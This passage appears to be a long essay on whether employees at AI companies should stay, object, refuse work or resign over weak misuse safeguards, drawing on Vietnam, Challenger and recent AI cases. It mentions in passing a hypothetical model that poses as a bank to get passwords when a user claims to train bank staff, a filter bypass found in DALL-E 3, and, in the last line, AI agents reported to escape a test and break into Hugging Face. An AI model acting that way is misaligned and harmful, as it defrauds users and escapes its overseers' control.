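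Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be the lesser evil. An aid agency that feeds refugees may also supply a warlord, but if it withdraws, people starve. Lepora and Goodin think the agency should admit that it is contributing to a wrong instead of pointing to its good intentions. Similarly, a safeguards researcher may be right to stay at a company whose product does harm, but she still has a reason to keep reducing her contribution to that harm.

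### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. His *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) tries to explain why the many officials who doubted the Vietnam War had so little effect. One reason it gives is the "effectiveness" trap. Officials valued their reputation for being effective above almost everything else, and the most ominous thing a colleague could whisper was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." So they kept quiet in front of powerful people and gave way on one issue to preserve their influence for the next. When the next issue came, they had the same reason to keep quiet. The trap also discouraged them from resigning, since anyone who left would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad.

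Officials who did speak up faced a friendlier obstacle, which Thomson calls domestication. When George Ball, an undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had heard the case against escalation, and the escalation continued. Thomson admits that he enjoyed being called his own boss's "favorite dove".

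The government also used doubters to defend the policy, because their doubts seemed to make them best able to soothe critical academics and clergy. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

AI companies can use their safety staff in the same way, a practice Ellen calls safety-washing. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. A respected researcher lends the company more credibility than an unknown one, so the people best able to improve safeguards may also do the most to make weak ones look adequate. This counts against staying even if their research is excellent.

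Staying may also change what a person believes. Thomson recalls officials, himself included, who got through 1965 and 1966 by telling themselves that peace talks were only months away. He also describes a meeting about how heavily to bomb, at which an assistant secretary said the "orchestration" should be mainly violins with some brass. After Thomson left to teach, he realised with a shock that the students around him might be numbers on the planners' charts. An employee who sees child abuse only as a percentage on a dashboard could become similarly detached. Ellen thinks working long hours among people with the same employer and similar pay makes it hard to keep a sense of perspective. Most people who join a company hoping to change their colleagues' minds probably underestimate their colleagues' influence on them.

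Thomson himself gives the best reply to all this. He concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or had left before 1966. Nobody can see the escalations that Ball may have prevented, so his influence could have been larger than it looked. People who object to everything lose their audience, so it is sensible to save some objections for later, but officials fell into the trap by saving all of them. An employee has a good answer to Thomson if she can name two or three occasions on which she used her influence, and what she lost by doing so, but not if she has spent three years waiting for the right moment.

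### A stay-or-leave calculation

Many of these considerations fit into one sum. Leaving removes a person's harmful contribution, loses their protective work, and has effects of its own. The first two need a discount because a successor will do some of the same work:

net effect of leaving = H × (1 − h) − P × (1 − p) + D

H is the harm that the person's work adds in a year, including any credibility they lend to weak safeguards, and h is the share of that harm that would happen even if they left. P is the harm that their protective work prevents, and p is the share that a successor would still prevent. D is the effect of the departure itself, through the signal it sends, its effect on remaining colleagues, and any good the person does in their next job. D can be negative, for example if the person leaving was the only one who objected in meetings. A positive total favours leaving.

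The shares depend on how long the post stays empty as well as how good the successor is. If the company takes five weeks to replace an engineer with someone equally productive, about 90% of the year's work still gets done, so h is 0.9. A safeguards specialist may be harder to replace. If that post stays empty for six months, p is 0.5 even when the successor is just as good.

The figures in this table are invented, in arbitrary units of harm.

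| | Safeguards researcher | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm added in a year (H) | 10 | 30 |
| Share that would happen anyway (h) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Harm removed by leaving | 2 | 3 |
| Harm prevented in a year (P) | 40 | 4 |
| Share a successor would prevent (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Protection lost by leaving | 20 | 2 |
| Effect of the departure (D) | +5 | +1 |
| Net effect of leaving | −13 | +2 |

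On these figures, the researcher should stay and the engineer should leave. The researcher's answer depends most on whether her protective work actually prevents harm. If managers ignore most of her recommendations, P might be 10 instead of 40. Leaving would then lose only 5 units of protection, and the net effect of leaving would be +2. She should also leave if a successor would prevent more than 82.5% as much harm as she does. With the original figures, her departure would need an effect of more than 18 to be justified, which is a lot to expect from one resignation.

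Whether the engineer should leave depends on who would replace her. If her successor would be as reckless as George's rival and do 10% more harm than she does, h is 1.1. Leaving then adds 3 units of harm instead of removing 3, and the net effect falls from +2 to −4. A much smaller change would also reverse the answer, because she should stay once h exceeds about 0.97. Nobody can estimate a successor's behaviour that precisely. When the net effect is this close to zero, she can reasonably decide on grounds that the calculation leaves out, such as whether she can accept taking part in the work at all.

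People who want to stay often assume that their harmful work is easy to replace and their protective work is not. This can be true, since a company may have hundreds of applicants who can write the code and very few who would also argue for delaying a launch. But if an engineer is so skilled that nobody else could build the safeguards, there is a fair chance that nobody else could build the product as well as they can.

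### The dispute over working at AI developers

People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to work at the companies that build it. Most of the argument is about loss of control and the race to build very advanced systems, and misuse gets less attention.

Ellen argues that even safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic does harm on balance, because other engineers make the models more complex faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them. Techniques for inspecting and steering models also make them easier to sell, and findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move researchers onto product work. Some critics go further and say that no new employee can slow a company that has to keep up with its rivals, so people with the right skills should work for independent testers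 or on policy.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at these companies, rejected that conclusion in a reply to Ellen. It said that working at a developer can be the best step for some people, even outside safety roles. In its guidance, it urges "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and says that the right choice depends on the person and the role. Ellen answered that readers can click straight through to a job advert without seeing any of this. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings Ellen complained about, saying that the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first.

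The two sides disagree most sharply about the effects of replacing the people who leave. The commenter who defended staying thought the replacements would be less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing would continue only slightly less effectively. Ellen would prefer the companies to have less talented and less reputable-looking staff, because they would build more slowly and reassure fewer people. Ellen also thinks it is a mistake to treat this as an individual choice. If career advisers and whole professional communities stopped endorsing these jobs, the companies would lose both recruits and respectability, which is close to what Glover meant by a spiral. But someone deciding now cannot count on that happening.

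People also disagree about what employees who stay should say in public. Some employees would welcome an international halt to the development of very advanced AI but avoid saying so in interviews, because a public row could reduce their influence at work. Their defenders point out that most large companies restrict what staff tell journalists. Critics reply that when researchers discuss only their technical progress, listeners assume the experts are content. The critics have the better case where a company would sideline someone for a brief and honest statement of concern, because the employee is then lending the company credibility and getting little freedom to criticise it in return.

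The case for staying is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. An investigator who closes a fraud ring's accounts achieves something that week, while years of safety research might achieve nothing if nobody knows how to control a very advanced system. But Ellen's point about selling products still applies. Reliable filters make a model acceptable to banks and schools, so the people who build them also help the company grow.

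### Conditions set in advance

Judgment can shift slowly, so it helps to decide in advance what would justify leaving. A useful condition is written down, dated, and specific enough that a friend outside the company could tell whether it has been met. "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" is too vague, because nobody will announce that it has. A better version is "I will resign if the company releases a model against the advice of its own misuse testers and gives staff no good reason within 30 days." The condition should depend on what the company does, not on whether it has kept to its policy, because companies can rewrite their policies.

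Some events should prompt an employee to reconsider whether to stay, but not to resign automatically. A cut in testing time is one, since it may have an innocent explanation. She could list the events that would make her reconsider and, separately, those that would make her leave, and give both lists to someone outside the industry. She can still change her mind later, but she will have to explain why to someone with no stake in the company.

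She can also test her own influence. Suppose she believes that each serious objection she raises has a 30% chance of changing a decision. If she is right and the outcomes are independent, eight objections would all fail only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). So if she raises eight and none works, her estimate was probably too high, and she should lower P in the calculation. If she has raised no serious objections all year despite having serious concerns, she has learned nothing about her influence and may be in Thomson's trap.

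She can check in a similar way how replaceable she is, by writing down who would probably take over her work, which decisions they would make differently, and how long the company took to fill the last such vacancy. If colleagues with no stake in her decision think her successor would do the protective work just as well, she no longer has her main reason for staying.

These conditions are of little use to an employee who depends too heavily on her company to act on them. If she spends her full salary, holds most of her wealth in the company's shares and has no close friends outside it, she will find reasons to think that the company has not quite crossed the line. It is easier to judge this honestly if she has saved enough to live for six months without pay and keeps some friends who would not mind if she quit.

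## Objecting and refusing work from inside the company

An employee who stays can start by objecting. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, three weeks before launch, that the new model will pose as a bank and ask for passwords if the user first claims to be training the bank's staff. The trick works in 60 of 200 attempts. She wants the company to fix this before the public can use the model.

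### From a manager to the board

An employee worried about a safeguard would normally tell her manager first, and he may settle the matter in an afternoon by asking the filter team for a fix. But he is probably also responsible for the launch date, and he can stop her concern without rejecting it by asking for another round of tests or promising a fix after the launch.

If he backs her, the safety team has to reproduce the result and rank it against everything else it has found. Concerns can get stuck here because another team would have to make the change. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, describes how safety researchers at OpenAI suggested nudging people to take a break from very long ChatGPT sessions. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small. The idea lapsed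 for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The concern was users' mental health rather than misuse, but a warning about fraud could easily lapse in the same way.

An executive can delay the launch or accept the risk. Accepting it may be reasonable if, for instance, account monitoring catches most impersonators within minutes. But employees may not know whose decision it is. Stelling and colleagues found companies' safety frameworks unclear about who has the final say or a veto. The median company scored 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

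The board can overrule the chief executive, but it depends heavily on what executives tell it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that directors and senior managers may not know whether their company is following its framework. If the manager, the safety team and the executive each forward 80% of the serious concerns they receive (an invented figure), only about half reach the board, since 0.8³ ≈ 51%. Those that do may be much weaker by then, as when "60 of 200 attempts" becomes "some residual fraud risk" on a slide.

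### What makes a channel credible

A hotline or similar channel lets an employee skip some of these steps. It works best if reports go to someone outside her reporting line, such as a board committee whose members don't earn a bonus for launching on time.

Anonymity matters because fear of retaliation keeps employees silent, as IZA World of Labor notes in its review of research on whistleblowing. But anonymity offers little protection when only three people have seen a test result. AIWI describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and work out who had access to the information. The team was looking for leaks to the press, not internal complaints, but an employee who has heard of the tool may not trust any promise of anonymity.

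The channel also needs a deadline for answering that falls before the decision, because an answer after 60 days is useless when the launch is in three weeks. The answer should be in writing and include the name of whoever accepted the risk and their reason, so that the tester can check the reason. If it is that monitoring bans impersonators within minutes, she can ask the monitoring team whether that is true.

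She is more likely to get such an answer if she asks for something specific, such as "The model posed as a bank in 60 of 200 attempts. Please delay the launch until this falls below 5 in 200, or tell me by Friday who has accepted the risk and why."

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In its 2025 safety framework, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the framework, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that executive. California's law requires more follow-up than these policies do. Large developers must run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter.

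The California law might not help the bank tester much. It covers staff who work on the most serious risks, and it mainly applies to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A monthly update could also come after the launch.

Employees could also raise concerns with outside reviewers. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, have committed to independent reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior managers, although some will censor themselves. A compliance review would still miss the tester's problem if the framework never mentioned fraud.

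### Evidence from company hotlines

Much of the evidence on internal channels comes from outside the AI industry. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in both.

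Stubben and Welch suggest that companies have problems whether or not anyone reports them, and that reports let managers deal with them before they become expensive. So an AI company whose hotline gets no reports may still have problems that staff don't trust the hotline enough to report.

The effect was modest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, which compared companies that differed by one standard deviation (a typical gap between companies) in how actively they used their internal reporting systems. Over three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. More active use was not associated with more reports to regulators, which should reassure managers who fear that a hotline will encourage staff to complain outside the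 company.

This evidence does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less, so good management may explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. Some managers avoid promoting a hotline because it creates records that opponents could subpoena.

The results also transfer poorly to AI misuse. About 55% of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment, and 8% were about workplace safety. Few are likely to have resembled a warning that criminals will misuse a lawful product. Lawsuits and fines also miss harm that nobody traces to the company. A fraud victim who never learns which model wrote the message won't sue its developer.

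### The Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger reached senior people in time but were overruled. They feared an accident, not misuse. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints stiffened in the cold. After the coldest launch up to then, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), engineers found that hot gas had blown past the rings. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed seal could kill a crew. The company set up a team to work on the problem, but he complained that it got too little support.

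On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night ahead, Boisjoly and his colleagues advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice without the engineers' agreement. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

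The managers replied mainly that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. The effect of temperature is hard to see from launches with damaged seals alone, so the presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at launches with undamaged seals. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage only about 1 time in 300. The engineers had only hours to prepare, and their charts did not include this comparison.

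Boisjoly testified that the meeting had also reversed the usual burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe rather than that it was safe. An AI company can decide who bears that burden long before launch week, by requiring its misuse testers to approve a release instead of only allowing them to object.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A manager in Utah signed it instead. McDonald's refusal might have stopped the launch if the procedure had required his signature.

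*On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists the Challenger disaster as a model case of whistleblowing, but before the launch the engineers warned only managers at their own company and at its customer, NASA. The commission that investigated the disaster found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never learned of the warning. A way to reach those officials directly would have helped more than arguing longer with the same managers.

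### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, went over his managers' heads. He tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time, and in late 2023 he found a way past the filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft told him to report this to OpenAI. He got no reply, so he published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. Jones said that Microsoft's legal department then told him to delete the letter, and he did.

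He wrote to US politicians in January 2024. That March, while still working for Microsoft, he wrote to its board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and to stop rating the app as suitable for everyone in the meantime.

He was concerned about both misuse and malfunction. Users could exploit the gap he had found in the filters, but harmless requests could also produce violent or sexual pictures. The request "car accident", for example, produced pictures of sexualised women beside wrecked cars.

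OpenAI said that the technique he had reported did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for raising them. Within days of his March letter, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. CNBC, which had reported on the letter, found that the prompt "car accident" still produced disturbing pictures. AIWI notes that Microsoft never took the product off the market, though it later updated some safety features.

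Jones had been raising the problem inside the company for about three months, so the timing suggests that publicity or the regulator prompted the company to act. The change was much narrower than what he had asked for. Blocking a phrase is quick, but the model can still make the same picture from a different phrase.

All six named whistleblowers whom AIWI profiles tried internal channels first, and only one, apparently Jones, still works for the company concerned. Some change followed in every case. These cases don't measure how often objections succeed, because AIWI chose them from more than 70, and objections that achieve nothing are less likely to become known.

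### OpenAI's debate over calling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the user's activity did not meet the company's standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

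The employees were worried about violence by a user, and they wanted to strengthen account monitoring, a safeguard that can lead to a call to the police. Their concern reached people who could act on it, but those people rejected it.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police visits cause. If one in 2,000 of the accounts that meet a looser standard belonged to a future attacker, the police would investigate 1,999 other people for each attacker. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that companies should be more open about their rules instead of reporting more users. But a low average risk is a weak answer to the employees, who had read the conversations and were urging the company to report one particular user. It is also unclear whether a report would have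 prevented the attack, since the police already knew the attacker, had visited her home several times, and had once temporarily removed guns from it.

OpenAI did change its policy on referring accounts to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack might not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the attacker's account. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, since the attacker had opened a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

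It is hard to say how much the employees influenced this. O'Leary wrote on 26 February, 16 days after the attack, that the company had started refining its criteria "several months ago". If so, the first changes came before the attack, and the debate in June may have contributed to them. But Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that OpenAI had not answered questions about the exact timing. The later promises followed a meeting with several Canadian ministers, so political pressure explains them better.

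People also dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a veteran political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, a team with a strong interest in the company's image had the final say. Internal records could help settle the question, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge a demand by British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

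### Refusing the work

An employee whose objection fails can still refuse to take part in the work. In September 2026, people who worry about AI argued over whether staff at the leading developers should do this instead of resigning. They were mostly concerned about loss of control, but their arguments also apply to misuse.

The case for refusing starts with the harm a company can do itself by firing someone. If it dismisses a respected engineer for declining a task on moral grounds, it risks a damaging headline and losing the trust of her colleagues, many of whom joined because its leaders seemed thoughtful. Managers would therefore rather negotiate, and may change something to keep her. If they give in, her colleagues learn that they can refuse too. While she keeps her job, nobody less scrupulous can take it. And because she risks that job every day she refuses, people have good reason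 to believe her objection is sincere.

Critics replied that the company can sideline an employee who refuses work instead of firing her. It can give her a comfortable job with no influence, stop inviting her to important meetings, and wait for a mistake that would justify dismissal. She then leaves when the company chooses, apparently for poor performance, whereas someone who resigns can choose the moment and explain why. Outsiders can also confirm a resignation easily, while they may never hear of a refusal. An employee who stays can also persuade herself that she is resisting when she is mostly drawing a salary.

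The critics are probably right that companies are more likely to sideline objectors than dismiss them, because sidelining causes the company less trouble. Dismissals do happen, though, and the reason is often disputed. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that three former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

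Refusing work achieves less when the company can easily sideline the person who refuses. Suppose an engineer won't adapt a model to help an interior ministry pick out protesters. Her refusal may delay the work by a week if three colleagues can do it, but by six months if she is the only person who understands the ministry's system. The longer delay gives managers a reason to listen. Staff who refuse together, as some might in a campaign like the one at Google DeepMind in 2026, are also harder to sideline.

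A narrow refusal is easier to defend than a broad one. Some people proposed that staff refuse all work until their company stops training new models. An employee who does this is no longer doing her job, and most colleagues would understand if she were fired. Her manager would have much less to complain about if she refused to build one feature and carried on with everything else. One researcher said he joined OpenAI already determined not to work on anything harmful, including making models more capable. He thought his experience was unusual, since he had a relaxed manager and an established reputation.

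Safety staff may find it harder to refuse work, because few of their tasks are obviously wrong. A tester whose manager gives her four days to test a model is doing useful work, even if that is far too little time. She could do the tests and refuse to sign a report that calls them adequate. That refusal is specific and denies the company something it wants from her.

Before refusing, an employee should ask for the instruction in writing and talk to a lawyer. She should then tell her manager in writing which task she declines and what would change her mind. She can also list being sidelined among her written conditions for leaving. If, for example, she used to attend every launch review and has attended none for three months, she has lost much of the influence that justified staying.

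### Evidence from failing democracies

Supporters of refusal have cited research on governments. Pinckney and Trilling (2025), in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, studied a random sample of periods in which elected governments weakened democracy. They examined what members of "pillars of support", the groups a government relies on to stay in power, did after turning against it. Noncooperation (withholding work or obedience) was particularly successful.

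*About Non-Cooperation*, a summary of research by the campaign group Free DC, covers 35 such periods between 1991 and 2021 and gives success rates of about 67% for noncooperation and 33% for verbal protest. Free DC wants people to refuse, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Even the ranking may partly reflect timing. Officials may be more willing to disobey a government that is already losing power, and noncooperation would then look effective because people choose it when they are about to win. Verbal protest is easier, so people also try it in hopeless cases.

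There are further reasons to doubt that the result applies to companies. A government can't quickly replace its judges or its army, while an AI company can often give a task to another engineer the same day. Officials who refuse may have a mass movement behind them, as in Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution, Pinckney and Trilling's case study. An engineer who refuses alone has no such support. Officials can also appeal to a constitution or an election result the government has violated, but an employee who objects to weak safeguards often can't name any rule the company has broken. However, an engineer usually risks her career rather than her freedom, so more people might be willing to refuse.

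The part of the theory most likely to carry over is that refusal works by withholding something the organisation needs. This favours people whose skills or signatures are hard to replace and gives everyone else a reason to find allies first. Pinckney and Trilling found that quiet diplomacy and relationship building were the most effective ways for activists to win over a government's supporters. A tester who has spent a year helping the product team fix bugs will probably get a better hearing when she asks it to delay a launch.

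## Resigning, quietly or in public

An employee may resign if managers have rejected her objections and stopped including her in launch reviews. The company then loses her labour, and her colleagues lose someone who argued for stronger safeguards. Other people may also learn something from her departure, depending on what she says about it.

### What the company loses and what others learn

Losing an employee's labour, like having an employee refuse work, puts pressure on a company mainly when that person is hard to replace. But employees who worry about misuse often work on the safeguards, so resigning may take away the work they most want done.

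A critic's resignation can change decisions even if the company fills the post quickly. Suppose seven people vote on each launch, and three of them usually want stronger safeguards. They need to persuade one colleague to get a majority. If one of the three resigns and her successor sides with management, the other two have to persuade two colleagues.

When an employee resigns over weak safeguards, what others learn depends on what she says and to whom. If she says she wants more time with her family, the company loses her labour and her criticism, and nobody finds out that the safeguards are weak. An honest exit interview informs managers, who have probably heard her concerns already. A public explanation can also reach customers, regulators and staff on other teams. A quiet resignation is therefore a poor way to improve safeguards unless the company badly needs her skills, though she may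 have moral reasons to leave anyway.

### What a costly exit shows

Outsiders may suspect that someone who resigns in protest is exaggerating. Economists call it costly signalling when an action is believable because someone insincere would have to give up too much to take it. Michael Spence, who developed the idea in 1973, used the example of a degree, which can show ability even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to get one.

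A person resigns over a concern only if it outweighs what they lose by leaving:

c > L − G

Here c is the most the person would give up to act on the concern, L is what they lose by leaving, and G is what they gain, such as a better salary elsewhere or public attention. Suppose an engineer forfeits $600,000 of shares and gains nothing. Observers learn that her concern is worth more than $600,000 to her. If a competitor also pays her a $500,000 signing bonus, they learn only that it is worth more than $100,000. With a $700,000 bonus, she would have had a reason to leave even if she had no concern.

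The same loss also means less to a rich person. An early employee with $20 million in the bank can give up $600,000 fairly easily, while a junior colleague with a mortgage might stay despite being just as worried. A lack of resignations is therefore weak evidence that staff are content.

A resignation that requires personal sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity but can be very poor evidence that the person is right. At a company with 2,000 employees, for example, each employee might have a 0.2% chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the safeguards are inadequate, and a 0.1% chance if they are adequate, since a few people will be alarmed anyway. If employees decide independently, the chance of at least one such resignation is 98% with inadequate safeguards and 86% with adequate ones. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the safeguards were inadequate should raise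 this to only about 22% on hearing that somebody had resigned in protest.

It matters more who resigned. If the observer had been watching one five-person team that tests for fraud, a resignation from that team would be about twice as likely with inadequate safeguards, and the estimated probability that the safeguards are inadequate should rise to about 33%. These figures are invented, but large companies will nearly always have someone willing to quit in protest. The reasons they give can be much stronger evidence than the resignation, especially if other people can check them.

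### Why most officials leave quietly

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), political scientist Edward Weisband and lawyer Thomas Franck studied 389 resignations by senior US officials between 1900 and 1970. The official protested publicly in 34 of them, or about 9%. Some of those who left quietly presumably had nothing to protest, so the figure doesn't measure what share of unhappy officials kept silent.

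Weisband and Franck attributed much of the silence to a belief that loyal members of a team do not criticise it when they leave. Officials who did criticise it were also unlikely to return to high office. British ministers protested far more readily, partly because a minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, and so keeps a platform and a political career.

Robert McNamara illustrates the American pattern. He left his post as US defense secretary in 1968 with grave doubts about the Vietnam War and went to run the World Bank. He did not fully explain those doubts in public until his 1995 memoir, too late to affect the war.

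AI researchers resemble the British ministers in some ways. They can reach the public through social media, and other employers want their skills. But those employers are often AI companies too, and may hesitate to hire someone who has just denounced a competitor. Some researchers also have to consider what their contracts let them say, as Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI over his equity showed.

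### Rotblat's silence and Parnas's essays

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. That March, by his account, he heard the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say at a dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late in the year that Germany had given up its own effort, he asked to leave, and he left the Los Alamos laboratory on Christmas Eve. He worried about what his own side would do with the weapon, so his case is a fairly close parallel to concern about misuse of AI by a state.

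He told the public nothing at the time. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He published his account in 1985, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The project carried on without him, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Thousands of people worked on it, so it could easily spare one physicist, and because he left silently, few of the others could have followed his example. He had far more influence afterwards. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him.

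David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in June 1985 from a US panel advising on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. His resignation letter came with eight short essays arguing that nobody could make the software trustworthy. Newspapers reported his departure in July, and *American Scientist* published the essays that autumn.

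Parnas was concerned about reliability, not misuse. He argued that large programs become dependable only after people have used them in real conditions and corrected the faults. The missile shield would have to work the first time, in a war that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy trying to defeat it. He had long advised the US Navy, so it was hard to dismiss him as an opponent of all military work.

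That December, the panel's remaining members reported that the software was feasible if designers chose a less centralised system. The government kept funding the programme and had spent about $30 billion by 1993, when the Clinton administration turned to more limited defences. The government never built the shield Reagan had described. Parnas started a long and useful argument among computer scientists, but the programme's cost and the end of the Cold War explain its fate better than his resignation.

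Parnas gave up only a part-time consulting fee of $1,000 a day, so his resignation was fairly weak evidence of his sincerity. That hardly mattered, because readers could judge his argument without trusting him. He also relied on general facts about software and revealed no secrets. An employee who thinks a safeguard cannot work in principle could argue the same way, but one who knows that a particular filter failed last month may have to disclose confidential information to prove it.

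### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and said he planned to study poetry. His work had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Tech Brew reported that his two-page resignation letter was about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter did not identify a safeguard that was failing or a decision he wanted the company to reverse.

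Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been in charge of its safeguards as a whole. Outsiders could learn more about misuse from a safety report the company published that week. The report described "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in Anthropic's latest model, including some support for developing chemical weapons.

Sharma's post drew roughly a million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). There is no sign that it made Anthropic more cautious. That same month, the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety framework (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The letter made no specific request, so it is hard to say what success would have looked like.

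### Jacob Coxon's resignation, day by day

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. He spent most of three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic.

Earlier that week, on Sunday 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned in a blog post about racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

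On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to get there first. He urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions". His concern was loss of human control. He predicted systems that could "hack anything", but he did not accuse either company of neglecting its defences against criminals.

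On Wednesday 9 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Another serving researcher, Samuel Marks, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, and that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

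*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company had an immediate comment. By then Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). That reply did little to address a complaint about the race itself.

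Politicians had responded by Thursday 10 September. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, but it concerned a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

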